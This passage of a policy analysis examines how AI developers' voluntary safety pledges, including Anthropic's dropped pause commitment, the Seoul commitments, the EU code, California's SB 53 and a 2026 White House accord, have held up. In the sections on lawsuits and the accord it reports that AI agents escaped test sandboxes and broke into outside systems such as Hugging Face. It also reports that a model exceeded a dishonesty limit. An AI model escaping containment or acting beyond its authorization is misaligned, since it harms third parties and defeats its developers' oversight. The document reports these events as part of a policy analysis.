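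The fullest defense comes from Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and later led the work on version 3.0 at Anthropic. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) stresses the pressure that the old policy put on the company's judgment. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have forced a pause, which would have greatly damaged Anthropic and, he thought, done little for the public. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities or that safeguards were on track. He does not think the company made any unreasonable judgments as a result, but he did not want it to stay in that position.

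He also thought Anthropic could not meet the higher requirements in time. Its leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years. In his view, securing model weights against state-backed attackers by then would have required a pause, possibly for years, or product limits with much the same effect. He argues that pausing alone would have made Anthropic look alarmist and encouraged its competitors.

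Karnofsky, who helped design the policies behind the halt promise, goes further and writes that he does not believe any frontier company will pause or slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. This is one person's prediction, and it helps his case for the change, but it fits the record so far.

#### A promise that Anthropic treated as its own

Neither Anthropic's announcement nor Karnofsky's essay mentions the Seoul commitments. Both discuss the pause as a unilateral commitment, although 20 companies, including all of Anthropic's main American rivals, had jointly promised to halt under similar conditions. If Anthropic had believed that its rivals would keep that promise, it would have had a reason to keep its own, as in the second version of the two-company example. The Seoul commitments do not seem to have convinced Anthropic that its rivals would do so.

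Anthropic and Karnofsky also disagree about the kind of problem they face. In the policy, Anthropic blames a collective action problem, which a reliable agreement among developers could in principle solve. Karnofsky writes that he does not see the race as a coordination problem or a prisoner's dilemma, since some companies close to the frontier would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. That alone does not rule out a prisoner's dilemma, because in the first version of the example each company gains by releasing while the other waits. His conclusion needs the stronger assumption that some rivals would rather race than have everybody hold back. No voluntary pledge could satisfy a company with those preferences, so only a rule imposed on it would work.

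Competition does not explain all of Anthropic's conduct. Two days after version 3.0 took effect, the company refused the Pentagon's demand to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, although OpenAI was ready to make an agreement. However, Anthropic could lose a government contract and still remain among the leading developers. It might have lost that position by pausing for several years under the commitment it dropped.

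#### The critics' answer

Critics reply that Anthropic had never really made a commitment if it could withdraw it whenever keeping it looked unwise. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, responding to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argued that a pause ultimately depended on whether Anthropic's leaders thought it was a good idea. Karnofsky answers that the policy was hard to change. He began pushing for the revision in February 2025, a year before it appeared. But a year's delay helps only if the company has to act on its promise within that year.

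The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the change as a matter of trust, though he credits Anthropic for its openness. He would rather a company withdraw a promise publicly than break it silently later or change it just before a release. Williams and Freund reacted negatively at first but came to a similar view. They already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they think keeping a promise nobody intended to follow would have given the company a reason to understate its risks.

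Williams and Freund still see real losses in Anthropic's change. A pause would have been a credible warning to the public, and a report that calls the risks unacceptable while justifying a release will attract less attention. Other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks without adding any new reporting. Williams and Freund also argue that if only collective action can solve the problem, as Anthropic says, the company should push harder for regulation. They add that it could have made more promises that did not depend on its rivals, such as a minimum level of spending on its safety goals.

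The critics are right that the old policy bound Anthropic less than many readers had believed, and Karnofsky accepts that the company was responsible for the misleading impression. But his argument is a strong reason to doubt any voluntary promise to halt. If a threshold that is costly to reach puts pressure on the people who decide whether a model has reached it, every signatory that judges its own models faces the same pressure. An outside judge would reduce that pressure, but the Seoul text does not provide for one.

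### Whether version 3.0 breached the Seoul commitments

The table compares the Seoul wording with Anthropic's new policy. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is an independent body that elects some of the company's directors.

| What the companies promised at Seoul | What Anthropic provides in version 3.0 |
|---|---|
| Thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated | Capability thresholds remain, but many of the strongest safeguards attached to them are recommendations for the industry |
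| Processes for going ahead only if the remaining risk would stay below the thresholds | The company weighs risks against benefits. If a comparison with rivals' risks plays a major role, the board and the trust must approve |
| No development or deployment, in the extreme, if safeguards cannot keep risks below the thresholds | A delay only if Anthropic has a clear lead or if its competitors have strong safety measures |
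| Public explanation of changes, with reasons | New policy and detailed explanation published on the same day |

On a plain reading, the policy no longer contains what the fourth undertaking requires. At Seoul, Anthropic promised to halt in the extreme case, regardless of what its competitors did, but it now says it cannot make such a promise alone.

Two main arguments support Anthropic. The first rests on the clause about changes, which applies to the companies' approaches "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII". The halt promise is in paragraph IV, so a company could claim that it is one of the approaches that may evolve. Anthropic did explain itself, as the clause requires. But if this reading is correct, any signatory could drop any part of the pledge just by publishing its reasons.

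The second argument is that Anthropic has not done what it promised not to do. Karnofsky wrote in February 2026 that the company had not yet gone ahead with a high-risk system, and no clear public case shows Anthropic releasing a model that it judged to be above an intolerable level of risk. On the available evidence, Anthropic has withdrawn from the substance of the halt promise but has not yet acted against it. The promise fails the third of the five tests, which is whether a promise keeps its wording. Anthropic has not yet fully faced the second test, which is how a company acts when keeping its promise is costly.

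No government or fellow signatory appears to have publicly called the change a breach. On a page updated in July 2026, Anthropic still lists its revised policy among the ways it meets the Seoul commitments. The company's largest rivals were badly placed to complain because they had added conditions of their own. Britain and South Korea had not objected to the missing frameworks either, though those breaches were much easier to prove.

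The order of events fits more than one explanation. Rivals loosened their promises before Anthropic did, which would be expected if coordination had kept companies to the pledge and was failing. But a promise that became hard to keep would also lapse this way if coordination had never mattered and companies had been willing to make it only while it demanded little of them. Anthropic's change would be better evidence that coordination didn't matter if OpenAI and Google DeepMind had still been keeping unconditional halt promises at the time.

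### The July 2026 AI Safety Index

In the July 2026 edition of its index, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause on their own if they approached their danger thresholds.

The index covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas. The institute collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public documents, journalism and a survey, which five companies answered. Seven outside reviewers then graded the companies in the areas they knew, and the institute averaged the grades, counting a C as 2.0 and the highest grade as 4.3.

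| Company | Overall grade | Average | Grade for safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

OpenAI has a C in the institute's table but a C+ in one passage of its text. The C is consistent with the other grades, which appear to be rounded down, since Anthropic's 2.66 would otherwise round up to a B-.

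Anthropic received the best grade for its framework even though one reviewer wrote that its retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". A detailed framework with a weakened halt promise can still be better than a thin one or none, but the ranking is a poor guide to which company would actually stop.

The institute is an advocacy group, which limits how far its grades can be relied on. It has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic risks from AI, and several of its reviewers share its concerns, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out. Mistral told Axios that the method penalizes companies that publish their models' weights, since those companies' customers decide which safety controls to build in. The reviewers could also choose how to weigh the indicators within each area, and the institute keeps their individual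 grades confidential. It acknowledges that it cannot independently verify companies' reports about themselves.

These limits matter less for the finding about pause pledges, because anyone can compare successive versions of a company's framework. The evidence is strong for Anthropic and OpenAI, whose changes are explicit, but thinner for Meta. In its discussion of safety frameworks, the institute attributes the observations about OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to a single reviewer and does not explain what Meta changed. The four changes also differ in size. OpenAI kept its requirements and added a conditional exception, while Anthropic removed its general commitment to pause.

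### Safeguards and restricted releases

Thresholds have sometimes changed what a company did. The best example is Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025. According to the forum post *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, it was the first of the company's models to trigger ASL-3 protections, because evaluators found that it might help novices build biological weapons. Anthropic could not show that the model had definitely crossed the threshold, but its policy required the stronger safeguards unless the company could rule that out.

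The protections took considerable work. Anthropic built classifiers, separate systems that check what users ask and what the model answers, and block dangerous material. It had to fit them into its products, get the cloud companies that sell its models to run them, and deal with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers blocked. It also limited how quickly data could leave its systems, to make the model's weights harder to steal.

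Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks in this area without something very much like the policy. This is unusually direct evidence of the policy's effect, as opposed to compliance with it. He has an interest in making the company look good, but he said this while arguing that other parts of the policy had done harm. He is less sure that the result was worth the effort. He also reports that employees disagreed about what ASL-3 security required. Some thought the company had to stop its own technically skilled staff from stealing a model, while others assumed a much lower standard.

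OpenAI took a similar step in July 2025. It treated ChatGPT Agent as having reached its "High" threshold for biological and chemical risks and turned on extra safeguards, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

In both cases, the company released the model with stronger protections and did not have to give up the product. Anthropic says that it was able to put its safeguards in place alone and at reasonable cost, and that this might not be true of higher levels. The two cases are evidence that a framework can change what a company does when the burden is moderate. But both thresholds came from policies that the companies had first adopted on their own in 2023, before Seoul, so the joint pledge explains little of that change.

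Anthropic restricted a model more strictly in April 2026, when it limited Mythos Preview to selected partners instead of selling it to the public. The Future of Life Institute reports that the model had found thousands of previously unknown weaknesses in widely used software, in some cases for less than $50 per run. Anthropic gave access to the launch partners of its defensive security program and to more than 40 other organizations that maintain critical software.

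This is the strongest example of voluntary restraint by a leading developer, because Anthropic gave up public sales of a model that was ahead of its rivals in a valuable skill. But its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the decision, because the policy's thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research, but not hacking. Anthropic addresses hacking in a separate framework written for legal compliance. The restriction also lasted only two months, until the company could offer the public a protected version. The obvious danger, concern about its reputation and government attention may all have contributed to the decision, and a company with a lead can wait more easily.

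No signatory is publicly known to have abandoned a model because its risks stayed above a threshold. By mid-2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had each endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind had said he would support a pause. As the Future of Life Institute notes, these statements applied only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on the same verifiable terms. None of the companies offered to pause first, and they did not say what would trigger a pause or who would decide when it could end.

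## Codes and frameworks with a law behind them

Under the Seoul commitments, a company that ignored its own safety framework risked little more than criticism. Lawmakers have since made some of the same promises compulsory. In its announcement of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic credits voluntary frameworks, including its own, with informing the laws in California, New York and the European Union. Williams and Freund also describe the frameworks as a foundation for regulation. This supports Chayes and Chayes' defense of modest beginnings, since legislators could copy the frameworks even where they did little to restrain the companies. But the laws let companies decide much of what their frameworks contain, and California's lets them decide almost all of it.

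### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, sets out one way to meet them. Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but they must obey the Act either way. The European Commission says in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that signatories can show they comply with the Act by following the code, which gives them less paperwork and more legal certainty than other methods.

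The code has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters apply to all providers of general-purpose models. The safety and security chapter applies only to the few companies whose models pose "systemic risk", the Act's term for risks from the most advanced models. Of the three, this chapter overlaps most with the Seoul commitments, but it is stricter. The Seoul commitments let each company choose almost any kind of threshold, while the code, as quoted by METR, requires signatories to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one the model has not yet reached.

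Companies still define the tiers themselves. xAI signed this chapter and then published a framework listing thresholds it "may utilize", so the Commission will have to decide how much vagueness to accept.

In *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, Bertuzzi (2025) reported that signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines than companies that refused to sign. Meta still refused, so the US administration overstated the pressure when it accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. But the choice was less free than at Seoul, where a company that stayed out faced no regulator.

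Kroet (2025) counted 26 companies among the first to sign, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM, OpenAI and Mistral. A later European Commission list had 21 full signatories, including Anthropic and Cohere. Some small firms on the Commission's earlier list, such as Accexible, were missing from the later one, and it is unclear why. No major Chinese developer is on the later list.

xAI signed only the safety chapter. It considered the rules on transparency and copyright harmful, according to Outlook Business (2025), and must show that it meets those duties in some other way. Meta signed nothing. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created "legal uncertainties" and went far beyond the Act, as Euronews (2025) reported. Meta therefore has the same legal duties as its rivals without the code's recognized way of meeting them.

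#### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that it can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Legislators have postponed other parts of the Act, but not the dates for general-purpose models. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), the rules for standalone high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, now start on 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk AI inside regulated products start on 2 August 2028.

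The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 providers received them, the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web reported in *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026). Some requests concerned the safety of the most advanced models. Others, on copyright and transparency, went mainly to companies that had stayed out of voluntary talks with the AI Office or had not published summaries of their training data.

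On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that AI providers should "get their house in order" and that the EU could recall a model in an extreme case (KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026)). The Commission is not publicly known to have fined anyone or recalled a model under these powers. Still, it took three weeks to begin asking companies for documents, whereas nobody was responsible for collecting the frameworks that companies promised at Seoul.

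### What California and New York require

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) on 29 September 2025. He had vetoed a stricter bill a year earlier (O’Melveny's *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation* (2025)). SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026.

The law requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The duty to comply is the important addition to the Seoul commitments. The framework must cover catastrophic risks, meaning incidents that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. The company must explain how it sets its risk thresholds, but the law does not fix those thresholds or require the company to halt when a model crosses one.

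The duty falls on developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). They must also report certain serious incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. SB 53 also protects whistleblowers and requires companies to publish a summary of their risk assessments before releasing a powerful new model.

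New York's RAISE Act imposes the same two basic duties, to publish a framework and to follow it, according to Gallagher. The version New York passed and a similar law passed in Illinois both have stronger requirements than California's, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The main disputes so far have arisen in California.

| | Seoul commitments | EU AI Act and code | SB 53 |
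|---|---|---|---|
| Applies to | 20 companies that signed | Providers of the most advanced models in the EU, whether or not they sign the code | Frontier developers with revenue of at least $500 million |
| Framework public? | Yes | Only a summary, and only if it helps to assess or reduce risk | Yes |
| Who decides the content | The company | The company, within minimum requirements | The company, on subjects that the law lists |
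| Largest penalty | None | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation |
| Enforcer | None | European Commission | California Attorney General |
| Enforceable since | Never | 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 |

California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is tiny for these companies. Gallagher compares it with OpenAI's valuation of $730 billion and Anthropic's revenue, which was approaching $20 billion a year in spring 2026. At that rate, Anthropic took in $1 million about every 26 minutes. If delaying a model cost Anthropic 2 percent of one day's revenue, it would lose more than the maximum fine for one violation.

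The two-company example implies that California's $1 million fine cannot deter a breach worth more than that to the company, even if the authorities detect every breach. The EU could fine a company with $20 billion in turnover up to about $600 million. A one-in-600 chance of paying that much has the same expected cost as being certain to pay California's fine.

The comparison leaves out some risks. The state could find several violations at once, and a court case brings legal fees, disclosure of internal documents and bad publicity. These may worry a company more than the fine.

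### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in early February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. It was the first model OpenAI rated "High" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework, meaning it might help someone cause serious harm by hacking. Within days, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking that framework and therefore the law, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

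According to the Midas Project, the "High" rating required safeguards against misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions, for example by deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

OpenAI replied that its framework was ambiguous on this point and that the critics had misread it. It said the framework requires the extra safeguards only if a model has both high hacking ability and long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. The company said that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked such autonomy, based on indirect tests and the judgment of its own experts, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure it.

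Several outsiders rejected this defense. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the text did not look ambiguous to him. Gallagher reports that Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, reached the same conclusion. The Midas Project added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led public rankings for completing tasks autonomously, so OpenAI could not be sure the new one fell short.

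Even if OpenAI read the framework correctly, it resolved the doubt in its own favor. It had done the opposite in July 2025, when it turned on extra biological safeguards for ChatGPT Agent without definitive evidence that the model was dangerous. It also explained its reading in the safety report released with GPT-5.3-Codex, rather than clarifying the framework beforehand. According to Gallagher, OpenAI announced in the report's introduction that it was activating the safeguards associated with a "High" rating, but conceded on page 29 that they might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

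The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but would not confirm or deny an investigation. No later action over the model is publicly known. The state may have investigated privately and found no violation, or it may never have opened a case.

SB 53 made such disputes more serious. When xAI released a model in August 2025 that exceeded the company's own limit on dishonesty, critics could accuse it of bad faith but not of breaking California law. OpenAI, by contrast, had to defend its reading as legally compliant. But the law gave outsiders no way to find out before the release whether that reading was correct, and they still have no answer. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged breach embarrassing because SB 53 demands so little. A company may choose its own plan and change it when necessary, as long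 as it follows the plan and is honest about it.

### Anthropic's separate framework for SB 53

Anthropic reduced its exposure to this kind of dispute by publishing a Frontier Compliance Framework, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, just before SB 53 took effect. Gallagher calls the framework significantly thinner than the policy because it defines levels of risk without committing the company to particular safeguards at each level. On her account, only this vague framework is legally binding, not the detailed Responsible Scaling Policy.

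This is a harsh description of the compliance framework, which is in some ways broader than the Responsible Scaling Policy. The risks it covers include hacking, for which the policy has no threshold, as well as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control. It also covers the protection of model weights and the response to safety incidents. But Gallagher's complaint is about how firmly Anthropic commits itself, not how many dangers it discusses.

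In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic writes that it wants to limit the policy to its most central measures against catastrophic risks and not "expand it to address every obligation we face". It therefore uses separate documents for legal requirements that go further than the policy or differ from it. The compliance framework also helps it meet duties in New York and the EU. Those duties would be awkward to fit into a policy that the company revises often.

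This arrangement is in some tension with Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53. Anthropic wrote that the law would formalize what it and many other developers already did, and gave its own Responsible Scaling Policy as an example. It also welcomed that companies would be accountable for the commitments in their frameworks "or face monetary penalties". It then made a different document, with weaker commitments, the one it could be penalized for breaking.

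Both explanations can be true. A lawyer would advise almost any company to leave ambitious goals out of a document that a court might enforce. Doing so may also have let Anthropic keep more detail in its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, which it would have had a reason to cut down if California had treated that policy as the legal framework.

### Lawsuits over the Hugging Face incident

SB 53 did not apply to the most serious known failure of 2026, the July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the duty to report covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. The public learned of the attack because OpenAI disclosed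 it, which the law did not require.

Those who have sued OpenAI have therefore relied on older, more general laws. On 29 September 2026, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued the company in San Francisco Superior Court. Lotz (2026) calls it a landmark case in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*. LASST is suing in its own name, not as a class action, and does not ask for damages.

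Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) sets out the three parts of LASST's argument. California's computer crime law forbids accessing a computer system "knowingly and without permission" or causing such access. A state law in force since January 2026 bars a company that developed or used an AI system from arguing in its defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. And the state's Unfair Competition Law lets a private party sue over unlawful business conduct if that party was itself injured.

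Each part has a possible weakness. OpenAI may not be able to blame its agents, but LASST still has to show that the company acted knowingly, and OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later. LASST answers that OpenAI knew before the attack that its agents were out of control, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. The injury LASST claims is also indirect. Its staff spent dozens of hours briefing officials and the public about the incident, time they could have spent on other projects. LASST's founder said it sued because Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, had not.

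LASST wants a court order barring OpenAI from accessing other people's systems without authorization, directly or through agents. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". No ruling is publicly known.

California brought its own case on 16 November. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance, which covers conduct that endangers the community. The state argues that OpenAI misled customers and the public by assuring them that it tested its models in secure environments under constant oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies.

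California is seeking an injunction, repayment of profits and fines of $2,500 per violation, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*. OpenAI has told the Attorney General that it lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the fines would total $200,000. If it counted each misled customer, the total would be far larger. An injunction might matter more, since it could change how OpenAI tests its models. OpenAI objects that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major developer has.

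The case also matters for joint pledges because it shows that a promise with no penalty of its own can still create legal risk. A company that publicly describes its precautions and does not take them may be liable for misleading people, whether or not it signed anything. Other states have taken a similar view. In August a group of attorneys general warned OpenAI that it may have violated consumer-protection and privacy laws (*MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026)). But because this kind of liability arises from what a company says about its conduct, it gives cautious lawyers another reason to recommend saying less.

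In late August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against a year earlier. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach another organization's security, and to strengthen their own cybersecurity throughout development. The company had said that its new precautions caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", so it had an interest in rivals bearing the same costs. Darren Kimura, head of the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors but might also be necessary.

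OpenAI's request fits the view that companies will accept an expensive precaution more readily if their rivals have to take it too. But OpenAI risked little by making the request. The Next Web reported that California's legislative session was in its final days, and OpenAI did not promise to monitor its models this way if the state failed to act.

### Whether the laws led companies to publish and update more

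Nine of the 20 companies that signed at Seoul also signed the safety chapter of the EU code, which allows a rough comparison with the other eleven. The table uses METR's count of frameworks in December 2025.

| Seoul signatories | Framework for severe risks | No such framework |
|---|---|---|
| Signed the EU safety chapter | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | IBM, Mistral |
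| Did not sign it | G42, Magic, Meta, Naver, Nvidia | 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

Seven of the nine companies that signed the EU chapter had a framework (78 percent), compared with five of the other 11 (45 percent). The code can't have caused most of this difference, because six of the seven had published their frameworks by February 2025, five months before the final code appeared. Only xAI finished its framework afterwards.

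Whether a company signed the code is also an imperfect guide to its legal duties. Meta has duties under the AI Act even though it refused to sign, and the code's safety chapter may not apply to IBM and Cohere, which signed but may not make any model advanced enough. Mistral could be obeying the Act with a framework it hasn't published.

The laws so far appear to have led few new companies to publish frameworks. METR listed the same 12 companies with published frameworks in December 2025 as in March. The December count came just before SB 53 took effect and eight months before the EU could impose fines. Mistral and Zhipu still had no published framework in June 2026.

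There is better evidence that they led companies to update their frameworks. As the legal deadlines drew near, five leading developers published or revised fuller versions. Meta's case is the most informative of the five because it would not sign the voluntary European code but replaced its framework in 2026, when California law required it to have one. By contrast, METR's December list recorded no updates from Cohere, G42, Magic or Naver, which are smaller, based outside the United States and Europe, or both.

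Frontier companies have other reasons to revise their frameworks, since each new model presents new problems. Amazon and Microsoft are large American developers, yet METR listed no update from either by December 2025. The laws probably sped up revisions at some leading companies. The Seoul deadline, which had no penalty, did more than the laws to increase the number of companies that published a framework.

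### Whether they led companies to promise less

If a law lets a company write its own framework and punishes it for breaking it, the company has a reason to promise less. Suppose companies A and B test their models the same way. A has promised that attackers will get past its safeguards less than 5 percent of the time, while B has promised only to use "appropriate" safeguards. If attackers succeed 10 percent of the time against both, only A has clearly broken its promise. Without a legal penalty, A's precise target might still be worthwhile because it earns trust.

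OpenAI and Anthropic fit this reasoning. OpenAI used one detailed framework for both purposes, and within days critics were comparing its conduct with the text. Anthropic put its legal duties in a document with fewer definite commitments, where a breach would be harder to show. Other companies' lawyers have presumably noticed the difference. But these are only two cases, and Anthropic separated its documents before the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex began, so it was not reacting to that dispute.

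The law explains much less about why companies retreated from promises to halt. METR found in December 2025 that nine of the 12 frameworks still had conditions for halting a model's release, and eight had conditions for halting its development. By mid-2026 the Future of Life Institute judged that four leading companies had weakened or voided their pledges to pause. SB 53 probably didn't prompt the retreat, because Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had all added conditions about competitors by April 2025, five months before Newsom signed it.

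Liability is an especially poor explanation for why Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. By then the company had a separate framework for SB 53. If Gallagher is right that the policy was not legally binding, keeping the commitment in it created little risk under that law. Anthropic's own explanation, mainly competition, fits the timing better.

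Lawmakers could reduce the incentive to promise less by setting minimum standards, as the EU code does with its measurable tiers. A company could not then escape a penalty just by leaving the difficult part out of its promises. According to Gallagher, the policy writer Dean Ball objects that AI changes too quickly for legislators to know what the best standards are. In his view, SB 53's lack of detail is arguably a strength.

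Gallagher accepts that politicians should not write technical standards, but she does not want companies to write them either. She points to financial reporting in the United States, where an independent board of accountants sets the rules and a federal regulator oversees it. Auditors alone would not solve the problem, she argues. Anthropic's compliance framework was easy to satisfy, so an auditor who compared the company's conduct with it would probably find that the company complied.

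The state laws may not last long enough for anyone to improve them. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws, but it did not propose a federal requirement for safety frameworks to replace them. If Congress followed this recommendation, American companies could still have legal duties in Europe, but their frameworks would again be voluntary in the United States.

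## The September 2026 White House accord and its deadlines

While California and the EU were starting to enforce laws on frontier AI, the Trump administration returned to a voluntary pledge. On 29 September 2026, the president and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also titled the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*), so the accord is not limited to future systems that outthink people.

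The six companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Elon Musk signed for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, so later announcements list SpaceX instead. All except xAI had signed the 2023 White House commitments.

### How the accord came about

Several security incidents preceded the accord. In the most serious, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes others. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models got onto the internet from a test and then entered other organizations' systems without authorization. Meta disclosed that a model had also reached beyond its test environment. Half of the signatories had therefore recently reported the kind of failure that the accord addresses.

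Public opinion gave the companies another reason to sign. NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes a meeting meant to calm Americans' fears about AI, while voters of both parties were opposing new data centers. Trump said the executives had also agreed to support local schools or help lower energy costs. A company seeking permission to build data centers can gain from a safety pledge even if the pledge changes little about its models.

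Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, drafted the accord. The idea came from a conversation he had with House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner the week before, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), which cites Semafor and Politico. Zuckerberg then consulted Nvidia's Jensen Huang and sent a draft to other executives before they met Trump for lunch at the White House. Two of Politico's sources said Huang and administration officials helped shape the text.

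Downs and colleagues would expect companies that write their own pledge to ask little of themselves. Meta's willingness to write and sign the accord is some evidence for this, because it had refused to sign the European code of practice in 2025. NPR also notes that the companies were already taking some of the steps in some form, or had promised them before.

Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the lunch, but neither company signed. Both had been among the first seven companies to make the 2023 commitments.

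### The four commitments

Mascellino sets out four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should establish.

1. Internal controls. Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical threats. Make sure that models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team. Check that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
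3. An outside check. Have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess whether the controls work.
4. Board oversight. Have an independent committee of the board supervise this work, hear from both the company's staff and the outside auditor, and make sure that the company fixes the problems they find.

If an agent escapes its test environment and reaches the internet, the company's controls should stop it or at least raise an alarm. If they do neither, the internal team should find out why and make sure the fault is fixed. The auditor should test the controls without relying on the team's word, and the board committee should hear from both. OpenAI's controls failed at the first step in July if, as the company says, it learned of the attack only from the victim.

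None of the four commitments requires a company to delay or withdraw a model. The board committee must make sure problems are fixed, but the company could release the model while its engineers work on them. On this point the accord is weaker than the promise to halt that companies made at Seoul.

Companies sometimes hold back without such a requirement. NPR reported that OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the signing. OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman said the company was pacing its progress, "which includes sometimes not training a model". Because the decision came before OpenAI signed, it can't be credited directly to the accord. The company was also facing strong public criticism over Hugging Face, which may have made a risky release less attractive than usual.

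The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. They wrote that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations", but committed to the steps regardless. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies understood "they have to self-police".

On the day he signed the accord, Trump promised never to stifle AI's growth. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president also praised working with AI companies over regulating them. These remarks made a law look less likely than it had in 2023, when the Biden administration presented its commitments as a bridge to government action. If the companies still keep the accord, fear of a federal law will explain their compliance less well than it did for the 2023 commitments, though members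 of Congress have since proposed several bills.

### The task force that oversees it

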